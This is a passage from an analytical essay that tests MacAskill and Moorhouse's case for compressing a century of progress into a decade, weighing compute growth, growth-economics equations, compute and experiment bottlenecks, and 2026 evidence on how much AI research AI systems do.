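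MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that training compute can still grow 10,000-fold. That is the increase from GPT-4 to the training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, but developers had already achieved part of it, and only a 400-fold increase remains from Grok 4. They also assume that algorithms become 5.4 times as efficient for every tenfold increase in training compute, as in recent years. A 400-fold increase in compute would then raise efficiency 80-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Together, these smaller gains would reduce the total ten-year increase in the moderate scenario from a factor of $10^{11}$ to about $3 \times 10^{8}$, or from 12× to 7× a year.

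The conservative scenario assumes that a lack of power has stopped training runs from growing, but it still has inference compute growing a thousandfold in ten years, which is not conservative. Buyers had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A thousand times as many, at 1.7 kilowatts each, would draw 34 terawatts. If chips became 28% more efficient each year, they would draw 2.9 terawatts, compared with the world's average electricity use of about 3.5 terawatts. At the faster rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic, they would draw 0.4 terawatts. Supplying that much may be feasible, but anyone who could do it could probably also power a larger training run.

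### From research effort to a century of progress

To convert effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology $A$. On the right, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

- $\lambda = 0.75$ means that researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. A hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast.
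- $\beta = 2.4$ means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The value comes from Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy.

If effort grows by a steady 4% a year, technology eventually grows by $\lambda \times 4\% / \beta$, or 1.25% a year. A century at that rate raises $A$ about 3.5-fold.

To get the same rise in ten years, technology has to grow ten times as fast. Because of duplication, this takes $10^{1/0.75}$, or 21.5, times as many researchers at the start. Effort then has to grow 40% a year to keep up the pace as ideas get harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total is

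$$21.5 \times 1.4^{10} \approx 620.$$

Research effort grows only about 50-fold in an ordinary century. Compressing a century's research into a decade takes about twelve times as much effort because so many researchers would be working at once.

Effort would build up gradually instead of jumping at the start, so the requirement is somewhat higher, about one doubling a year. Solving the equation gives almost exactly this if growth starts at parity, where AI has already doubled the total effort. In the conservative scenario, effort grows 5× a year, which yields about 300 years of ordinary progress in the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse then raise the requirement tenfold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which brings it to 10,000-fold growth over the decade, or 2.5× a year.

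In their summary, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the conservative increase in research effort as "ten billion-fold". The figure in their table is ten million, which matches growth of 5× a year. This smaller figure is still 1,000 times the requirement.

### Is AI effort growing 600 times as fast, or 80 times?

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times as fast as human effort. They compare percentages. Growth of 25× a year is an increase of 2,400%, and 2,400 divided by 4 is 600. Doubling times give a very different answer:

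$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 25} = 0.215 \text{ years}, \qquad \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.04} = 17.7 \text{ years}$$

AI effort doubles every 2.6 months and human effort every 17.7 years, a ratio of about 82.

The ratio of the two growth percentages depends on the period chosen. Over a month, AI effort grows 31% and human effort 0.33%, so the ratio is 94. Over a decade it is about 200 trillion. The ratio of doubling times is the same for any period, so 80 to 1 better describes how much faster AI effort is growing.

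The difference affects one of their strongest claims, that total research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. Dividing 2,400% by 100 leaves 24% a year, still much faster than 4%. But if the doubling time became 100 times as long, or 21.5 years, AI effort would grow more slowly than the number of human researchers. Neither rate comes close to producing a century of progress in a decade.

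That conclusion depends mainly on whether total effort at least doubles every year after parity, and little on the comparison with human researchers. Growth of 25× a year is 4.6 doublings, so AI progress could slow by a factor of 4.6 and still meet this condition, or by 3.5 with the allowance for experiments. Growth of 7.5× is 2.9 doublings, so progress could slow by a factor of only 2.9, or 2.2 with the allowance. This is a reasonable margin, but far smaller than a factor of 100.

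### Newer measurements

Two of the inputs have grown at least as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about 5× a year. For inference, Epoch AI's *Publications* lists an estimate from November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6×. Memory bandwidth probably explains much of the gap, since the total across AI chips has grown 4.1× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

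Multiplying the 4.6× yearly growth in capacity by a 3× yearly gain from algorithms gives growth of about 14× a year, though this counts some progress twice if the capacity figure already includes better software. The 14× rate also depends on spending that cannot keep growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×.

Growth in algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. Estimates range from 1.6× to 60× a year, and several are close to 3×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that imply the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports 2.5–3.5× a year for most methods that hold performance fixed, but gives 6.3× as its overall best guess.

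The highest estimates come from comparing finished models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) placed models on a common capability scale and found efficiency gains of about 9× a year among those with the best algorithms. The range was 3× to 40×, mainly because it is unclear how much capability extra compute adds when the algorithms stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. This measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to repeat an existing achievement, which may be easier than advancing the frontier because they can train a small model on the output of a larger one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy thinks 60× is too high for this kind of progress and 3× too low.

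At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimated a gain of only 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that such figures are low because the most important improvements help large models far more than small ones. On a logarithmic scale, it attributes 72% of the gains measured at 2023 levels of compute to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but for models trained with $10^{16}$ FLOP, the gain may have been only 20-fold, or 1.35× a year.

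Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the progress could come from better training data rather than algorithms, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold.

The dependence on scale is a particular problem for the conservative scenario, in which algorithms improve 2.5× a year even though training compute has stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that past gains would have looked much smaller without growth in compute. The table shows how fast AI research effort would grow in that scenario under other assumptions. "Full" means running costs fall as fast as algorithmic efficiency rises, and "square root" applies the weaker relation from the footnote. The last column also lowers inference compute growth to 1.5× a year, about what cheaper chips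 would provide if spending grew only as fast as the economy.

| Algorithmic efficiency per year | Inference 2×, full | Inference 2×, square root | Inference 1.5×, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35× | 2.7× | 2.3× | 1.7× |
| 1.6× | 3.2× | 2.5× | 1.9× |
| 2.5× | 5.0× | 3.2× | 2.4× |
| 9× | 18× | 6.0× | 4.5× |

Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires research effort to grow about 2× a year, or 2.5× with the allowance for experiments. Most combinations of assumptions pass the lower threshold, so the conclusion holds even if any one input is considerably wrong. It fails if algorithms improve slowly and inference compute also grows slowly. These could easily happen together, because companies buy chips as models keep getting better and would probably buy fewer if that progress slowed.

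### When parity would come

Knowing that AI research effort is growing fast from a tiny base isn't enough to predict when it will match human effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI starting with the equivalent of 100,000 expert human researchers, about a hundredth of the human total. It would then reach parity in 1.4 years if it grew 25× a year, or 2.3 years at 7.5× a year. Starting from a millionth of the human total, it would take 4.3 or 6.9 years, respectively.

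These calculations apply only once a model can do a researcher's whole job, because running more copies of a model doesn't give it abilities it lacks. The date of parity therefore depends mostly on what AI can do, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's evidence on this comes largely from benchmarks. GPT-4 did barely better than random guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions, and 18 months later the best models beat experts. The length of task that AI could complete had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would take three to six years for AI to be able to complete many month-long tasks.

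That trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. One of its researchers commented under the LessWrong announcement of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the doubling time since 2024 had been three to four months, though this estimate was based on only six models. The paper's web version is more cautious than the PDF, adding that a high score on science questions doesn't mean a model is close to replacing researchers, and that the returns to larger pretraining runs appear to be diminishing faster than before.

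### Whether more copies mean more discoveries

Copies of one model have had the same training, so they may tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Duplication could then be worse than among human researchers, who differ in background and taste. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the opposite, citing work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication among people is a decline in average ability as research expands and less able people join. That decline wouldn't happen with AI, but this doesn't address whether the copies would have similar ideas.

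MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that one better mind can be worth more than a great many others. Their example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a "world" team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on moves suggested by four strong players. If they are right, adding copies of equal ability may achieve little in some kinds of research.

A footnote tests a more pessimistic assumption, that progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. In the conservative scenario, technology would then advance 13 times as fast as today at the end of the decade. Because effort builds up gradually, technology would average about seven times today's speed over the decade, which amounts to 70 years of progress. This calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that under the logarithmic assumption their case "no longer seems clear".

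Critics also object that the comparison includes improvements in AI hardware and software but counts only the number of human researchers, whose tools improve too. If better tools made each person 10% more productive every year, human effort would grow 14% a year, and the headline ratio of doubling times would fall from 82 to 24. This adjustment would hardly affect the projected century of progress, which depends on how fast total effort grows. Bloom and colleagues' data also cover decades in which researchers' tools kept improving, so the equation already reflects much of that benefit.

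The equation also includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but the philosopher David Thorstad raises a related objection about intelligence itself. According to an online *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Moorhouse gives a partial answer in his comments under the announcement of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Even if AI never became smarter than people, he writes, technology would advance faster because the quantity of AI research would grow so quickly. This answer applies only after parity, because AI must become more capable to get there, and slow gains in ability would delay it.

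## Whether computing power and experiments would hold machine researchers back

To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiplied the research effort they thought necessary by ten. Whether ten is enough depends on how far extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Researchers with plenty of time can choose their experiments better and learn more from each, but they still have to test their ideas eventually. The best evidence comes from AI research, because testing an idea there mostly takes computing power, which has a known price.

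### How easily one input replaces another

Economists often describe production from two inputs with this function:

$$Y = \left[aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $K$ the compute available for experiments, $L$ cognitive labour and $a$ the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute.

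When $\sigma$ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a fixed amount of the other. When $\sigma$ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits output. At $\sigma = 0$, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with cars and steering wheels.

Suppose $K$ and $L$ both start at 1, $a$ is 0.5, and labour rises to 1,000 while compute stays the same. If $\sigma = 0.5$, then $\rho = -1$ and

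$$Y = \left(0.5 + \frac{0.5}{1{,}000}\right)^{-1} \approx 2.$$

If $\sigma = 2.58$, then $\rho = 0.612$ and

$$Y = \left(0.5 + 0.5 \times 1{,}000^{0.612}\right)^{1/0.612} \approx 330.$$

| $\sigma$ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.89 | 16× | about 300× |
| 1 | 32× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330× | no limit |

A value slightly below 1 does imply a ceiling, but the ceiling can be so high that it hardly matters for years.

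The weight $a$ can matter as much as $\sigma$. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) assumed that $\sigma$ is 1, which turns the formula into $K^a L^{1-a}$. They set $a$ at 0.20 because American research organisations spend about 80% of the value they add on staff. A thousandfold increase in labour would then multiply output by $1{,}000^{0.8}$, or about 250. AI companies spend a far larger share on computing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight were one third, the same increase in labour would raise output only tenfold.

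### Two estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies minimise their costs, the production function implies

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant},$$

where $w$ is the wage and $r$ the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and compute per employee rose by even more than the price ratio. The regression gave $\sigma = 2.58$, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 in simulations.

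This version assumes that a given amount of compute is equally useful whatever the size of the latest models. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers also need experiments near the size of frontier models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version, which replaces $K$ with the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. The resulting estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

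The results conflict because one version uses the price of compute, which fell, and the other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment, which rose. If training compute grows 4× a year and a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, such an experiment costs about 2.7 times as much as a year earlier ($4/1.49$). In both versions, compute took a growing share of research spending. If its price was falling, companies must have readily switched to it from labour, which means the two are substitutes. If the price of experiments was rising, companies must have paid more because labour could not replace them, which means experiments and labour are complements.

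Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They point out that if the simple version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result. But their data for the frontier version are worse. They had no separate figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year.

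As they admit, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Compute per employee can then vary only with training compute, which the regression already controls for, and with headcount. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends entirely on changes in headcount.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio would not bias $\sigma$ if the true ratio were constant, but it may well have changed as the companies grew.

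The other data are rough too. The headcounts include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company used. When they restricted the sample to 2020 and later, the higher estimate fell to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so complements are possible even in that version. Calculating compute prices differently gave 0.89, which is below 1, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

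Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. The paper suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling labour is probably too small a change to settle the question. With $a = 0.5$, it raises output by 33% if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and by 47% if $\sigma$ is 2.58, and few managers could tell these apart. A tenfold increase in labour would raise output to 1.8 or 4.6 times its original level, respectively. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using AI labour in such experiments, which would make increases of that size affordable.

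### Tasks that machines cannot do yet

Labour itself can have a bottleneck if people still have to choose the questions and judge the results. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a range of tasks, of which machines can do a share $\alpha$. Even with unlimited machine labour on those tasks, research output cannot exceed

$$R_{\max} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

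where $L$ is the number of human researchers and $\sigma$ now describes how easily one research task can replace another. If tasks can't replace each other at all ($\sigma = 0$) and machines do 90% of them, people can concentrate on the remaining tenth, so output rises at most tenfold. If $\sigma$ is higher, researchers can also do more of the cheap tasks and fewer of the scarce ones, for example by running ten analyses instead of agonising over which one to run.

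| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if $\sigma = 0$ | Ceiling if $\sigma = 0.61$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 6× |
| 90% | 10× | 370× |
| 99% | 100× | 130,000× |

With a limited amount of machine labour, output stays below these ceilings. If machines supply 100 times as much labour as the human staff and $\sigma$ is 0.61, Tadepalli's formula gives a 5.5-fold rise in output when machines can do half the tasks and a 68-fold rise when they can do 90%. When they can do only half, even unlimited copies would add almost nothing more.

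The value 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the whole economy. In GATE, investment buys compute and better algorithms, these automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Users can choose how strongly the remaining human tasks limit output. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model oversimplifies tasks by not distinguishing manual from cognitive ones. It therefore can't represent a laboratory where machines do all the cognitive work long before they can do the manual work.

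Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated the growth in the automated share indirectly. He combined METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete with the distribution of task lengths in METR's test suite. On his central estimate, each time the length of tasks AI can complete doubles, machines take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

This may be too fast. Test designers need to pay skilled people to attempt every task, so a test suite probably contains fewer very long tasks than real research does. It also leaves out work that is hard to score automatically.

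### Can software progress feed itself?

The software feedback loop in MacAskill and Moorhouse's faster scenarios works only if improvements don't get harder to find too quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains this condition with an example.

One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of its software. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. The total time for infinitely many doublings would then be

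$$2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + \dots = \frac{2}{1 - 0.75} = 8 \text{ months,}$$

though in reality physical limits would stop the process earlier.

Eth and Davidson summarise this in one number, $r$, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1. In the growth equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse used, $r$ equals $\lambda/\beta$, and their values for the whole economy give $0.75/2.4$, or 0.31. Software seems to respond much better to research. Eth and Davidson collected estimates ranging from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, in a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

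They raised these figures to roughly 1 to 4 because the underlying data miss many improvements in what AI can do. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had increasing computing power for experiments, while the scenario holds it constant. Both adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move $r$ across the threshold.

Eth and Davidson describe several ways around a shortage of compute. Machine researchers could check experiments for mistakes before running them and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They could also work on prompts and other improvements that need little compute. Or they could extrapolate from small models to large ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

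Whitfill and Wu partly answer the argument that more efficient algorithms would also reduce the computing power needed for experiments. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to repeat an experiment on last year's models, but they also make frontier models more advanced, so a fixed stock of chips still allows the same number of experiments at the frontier. Extrapolating from small models helps, but it removes the bottleneck only if researchers keep getting better at it. If they can always learn from models a thousandth of the size, but never from smaller ones, the number of useful experiments rises a thousandfold once and then stops growing.

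In Whitfill and Wu's own model, if $\sigma$ is above 1, progress speeds up when $r$ is above 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the fixed compute eventually limits research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

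The time needed to train each new model is another obstacle. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use some of their efficiency gains for speed. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a run could take a third of the time and still produce a model equivalent to one trained with ten times the compute at the earlier efficiency. Developers have recently made their runs longer, but they would have more reason to shorten them if models became outdated within weeks.

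#### Newer estimates of the feedback

Tadepalli separates two conditions that both have to hold. Machines must become efficient enough to supply more labour from the same chips, and they must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. He divides the growth of each by the growth in research effort, for which he uses AI companies' staff numbers. All rates are logarithmic:

$$r_{\text{efficiency}} = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07, \qquad r_{\text{tasks}} = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1-0.61) \times 0.86} \approx 3.5$$

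In the fraction for tasks, 1.93 is the yearly growth in the length of task AI can complete, 0.46 is the share of that growth due to software, and 1.31 measures how quickly long tasks become rare. If research tasks could not replace each other at all, this ratio would still be about 1.35. By his figures, then, the human tasks are a weaker obstacle than the speed at which AI gets cheaper to run.

Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. Uncertainty about efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the variation in outcomes. He also leaves the compute needed for experiments out of the model, so no result from it could answer Whitfill and Wu.

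Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a better model adds to research. They measure ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 7 points. If $r$ is 1, progress sustains itself only if those 7 points triple research effort, or add about 15% per point. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has added about 9%. At that rate, tripling efficiency would raise research effort only 1.9-fold.

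The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty about $r$. If $r$ were 1.7 instead of 1, 9% would be enough, and 1.7 is within both Tadepalli's range and the range given by Eth and Davidson. The 9% is also based on self-reported productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising.

They also expect progress to come in spurts, because AI will improve some algorithms much more than others. If a program that moves data through a chip already runs at 50% of the maximum speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, total compute use falls only by about half. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) lists several such bottlenecks but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

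Companies can also buy more chips as AI earns them more money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this feedback in a simulation, where fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, one threshold for explosive growth, automating 13% of tasks, assumes an elasticity of 1 between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks. According to both sources, growth can still accelerate with bottlenecks if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

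### Experiments that need more than a computer

MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade requires effective research effort to grow about 1,000-fold before any allowance for experiments. Suppose experiments and thinking have equal weight, as in the first example. If $\sigma$ is 2.58, thinking would have to grow about 3,100-fold with no increase in experiments, which is within the 10,000-fold that their allowance for experiments provides. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, no amount of thinking is enough unless the capacity for experiments also grows at least 500-fold.

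For AI research, growth on that scale is conceivable. The world's stock of AI computing power would grow 500-fold in six years if it kept tripling annually. Laboratories, test animals and patients can't multiply nearly as fast, and many experiments take a long time however many of them run at once:

| Step | Typical time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Making and testing a chemical mixture | Minutes to days | Robots that work day and night |
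| One generation of wheat | 4–6 months in a glasshouse | Longer artificial days, which cut it to about two months |
| One generation of mice | About 10 weeks | Very little, as pregnancy alone takes three |
| Testing a drug in people | About 10 years | Better candidates and larger trials |
| Building a particle collider | 14 years for the Large Hadron Collider | Faster funding and construction |

Parallel work helps only when one experiment doesn't depend on the result of another. A biologist who needs ten successive generations of mice has to wait about two years, however many mice the laboratory has.

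Thinking can be a small part of the time it takes to develop a vaccine. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it 11 months later. The main trial enrolled 30,000 people and gave half of them a placebo. Researchers then had to wait for enough participants to fall ill, and the final analysis used 196 cases. Faster thinking would not have made people catch the virus sooner, though a trial with twice as many volunteers would have reached 196 cases in about half the time. The two days also leave out the years of earlier research that the design relied on.

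Most drugs take much longer. BIO, an American biotechnology trade group, reported in 2021 that clinical testing and approval took 10.5 years on average, and that only 7.9% of drugs entering human trials reached the market. If the earlier laboratory work takes five years, making it instantaneous would shorten the whole process by only about a third. Choosing better drugs to test could achieve more. If every candidate succeeded, the same number would yield almost 13 times as many approved drugs. This is an upper limit, but it shows that better thinking can avoid many failed experiments, even where it can't make successful ones faster.

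Simulation can sometimes replace measurement altogether. By 2022, DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories had determined in half a century. It could do this because it was trained on those laboratory results, and few fields have such a large and consistent set of data.

Simulating from physical laws needs less data but much more computing. A standard simulation of moving atoms advances by about two femtoseconds ($2 \times 10^{-15}$ seconds) per step, so simulating one second of a protein's motion takes $5 \times 10^{14}$ steps. At a million steps per second, close to the speed of the fastest specialised machines for a small protein, that would take 16 years. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so the steps can't be run in parallel on more machines.

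Better experimental design gives smaller but more dependable gains. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald showed that researchers who check their data after every observation and stop once the answer is clear need, on average, about half as many observations as they would with a fixed sample.

Automated laboratories mainly increase the number of experiments. In work published in 2020, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool did 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture of catalysts six times as active as the one it started from. Interpreting the results can be harder than producing them. In 2023 a team in Berkeley reported that its automated laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days, but chemists who re-examined the data concluded that none of the materials was new.

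Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a biophysicist by training, guessed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He accepted that cells, animals and trials would still take time, but expected AI to invent better instruments and to make trials faster by finding drugs with larger effects. A trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. But drugs now take an average of 10.5 years to go from entering trials to approval, and at that pace a drug that entered trials at the start of Amodei's decade would not be approved by its end.

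## How much research work machines did by late 2026

MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth rates apply only once AI systems can do almost all the thinking that research requires. By the end of 2026 there was direct evidence of how close the systems were to that point, although much of it came from the companies that make them.

The evidence means different things for different kinds of work. A machine can do a task somebody has specified, such as writing a program to analyse a dataset. It can lead a project, which includes deciding what to try next and when a result is good enough. It can choose which questions deserve a project. Its work can also make a whole field advance faster, but doing a large share of the tasks doesn't necessarily have that effect. For example, if coding wasn't what slowed a laboratory down, machines could write all of its code without speeding up its discoveries.

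### Doing tasks

The best-known outside measurement is the time horizon, whose method METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes. People with the right expertise do a set of software and reasoning tasks while METR records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. They succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline, which can be written as

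$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as $t$ grows, and $h$ is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person four hours, but reaches 99% only on tasks that take about ten minutes. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably do two days of work.

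METR's horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview a month later but could only put its horizon at "at least 16 hours", and called any measurement above that unreliable. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that this is because the test has too few long tasks, which are expensive to build and validate. When a model solves nearly every task, the few remaining failures determine where the curve crosses 50%, and one or two tasks can move the estimate by many hours.

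Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't always represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since 2025, which took place in a range where difficulty does rise with task length.

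In November 2026 METR released an update with much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. This is partly because developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer. Such tasks are also easier to put in a benchmark.

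Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google released on tasks inside their own companies. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's chart. Although the data come from developers, they count against the developers' claims, which makes them more credible. Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail.

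Studies of software outside the AI companies also find a gap between tasks and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 summary by MIT Sloan. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Writing code faster does little to shorten the time a team spends deciding what would be useful to build or testing whether the code works. Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 also covers only the writing of code, so it doesn't show that Claude did 80% of the work.

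### Leading projects

Anthropic also publishes a figure for larger pieces of work, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leading" is level four on the company's automation scale, at which people still supervise the work. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A constant bias in the ratings would distort the share at any one time more than the trend, but nobody outside the company can check either.

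*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this rise, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A logistic curve through 1% in February and 26% in August would rise even faster, reaching 92% by February 2027. But this assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter of the work, and a company would normally hand over the easiest work first.

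OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention, so fewer than half of all attempts at tasks of that length succeeded without it. OpenAI's more ambitious goal, for March 2028, is a model that can advance deep learning research itself, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

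The most direct outside test of AI agents on whole research projects is small. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome.

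Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge a machine's attempt to redo their work harshly. The models are also no longer the newest. But the agents succeeded at the programming and then failed at deciding what would count as a good answer, which fits the weakness in judgment that METR later found with a different method.

### Choosing questions

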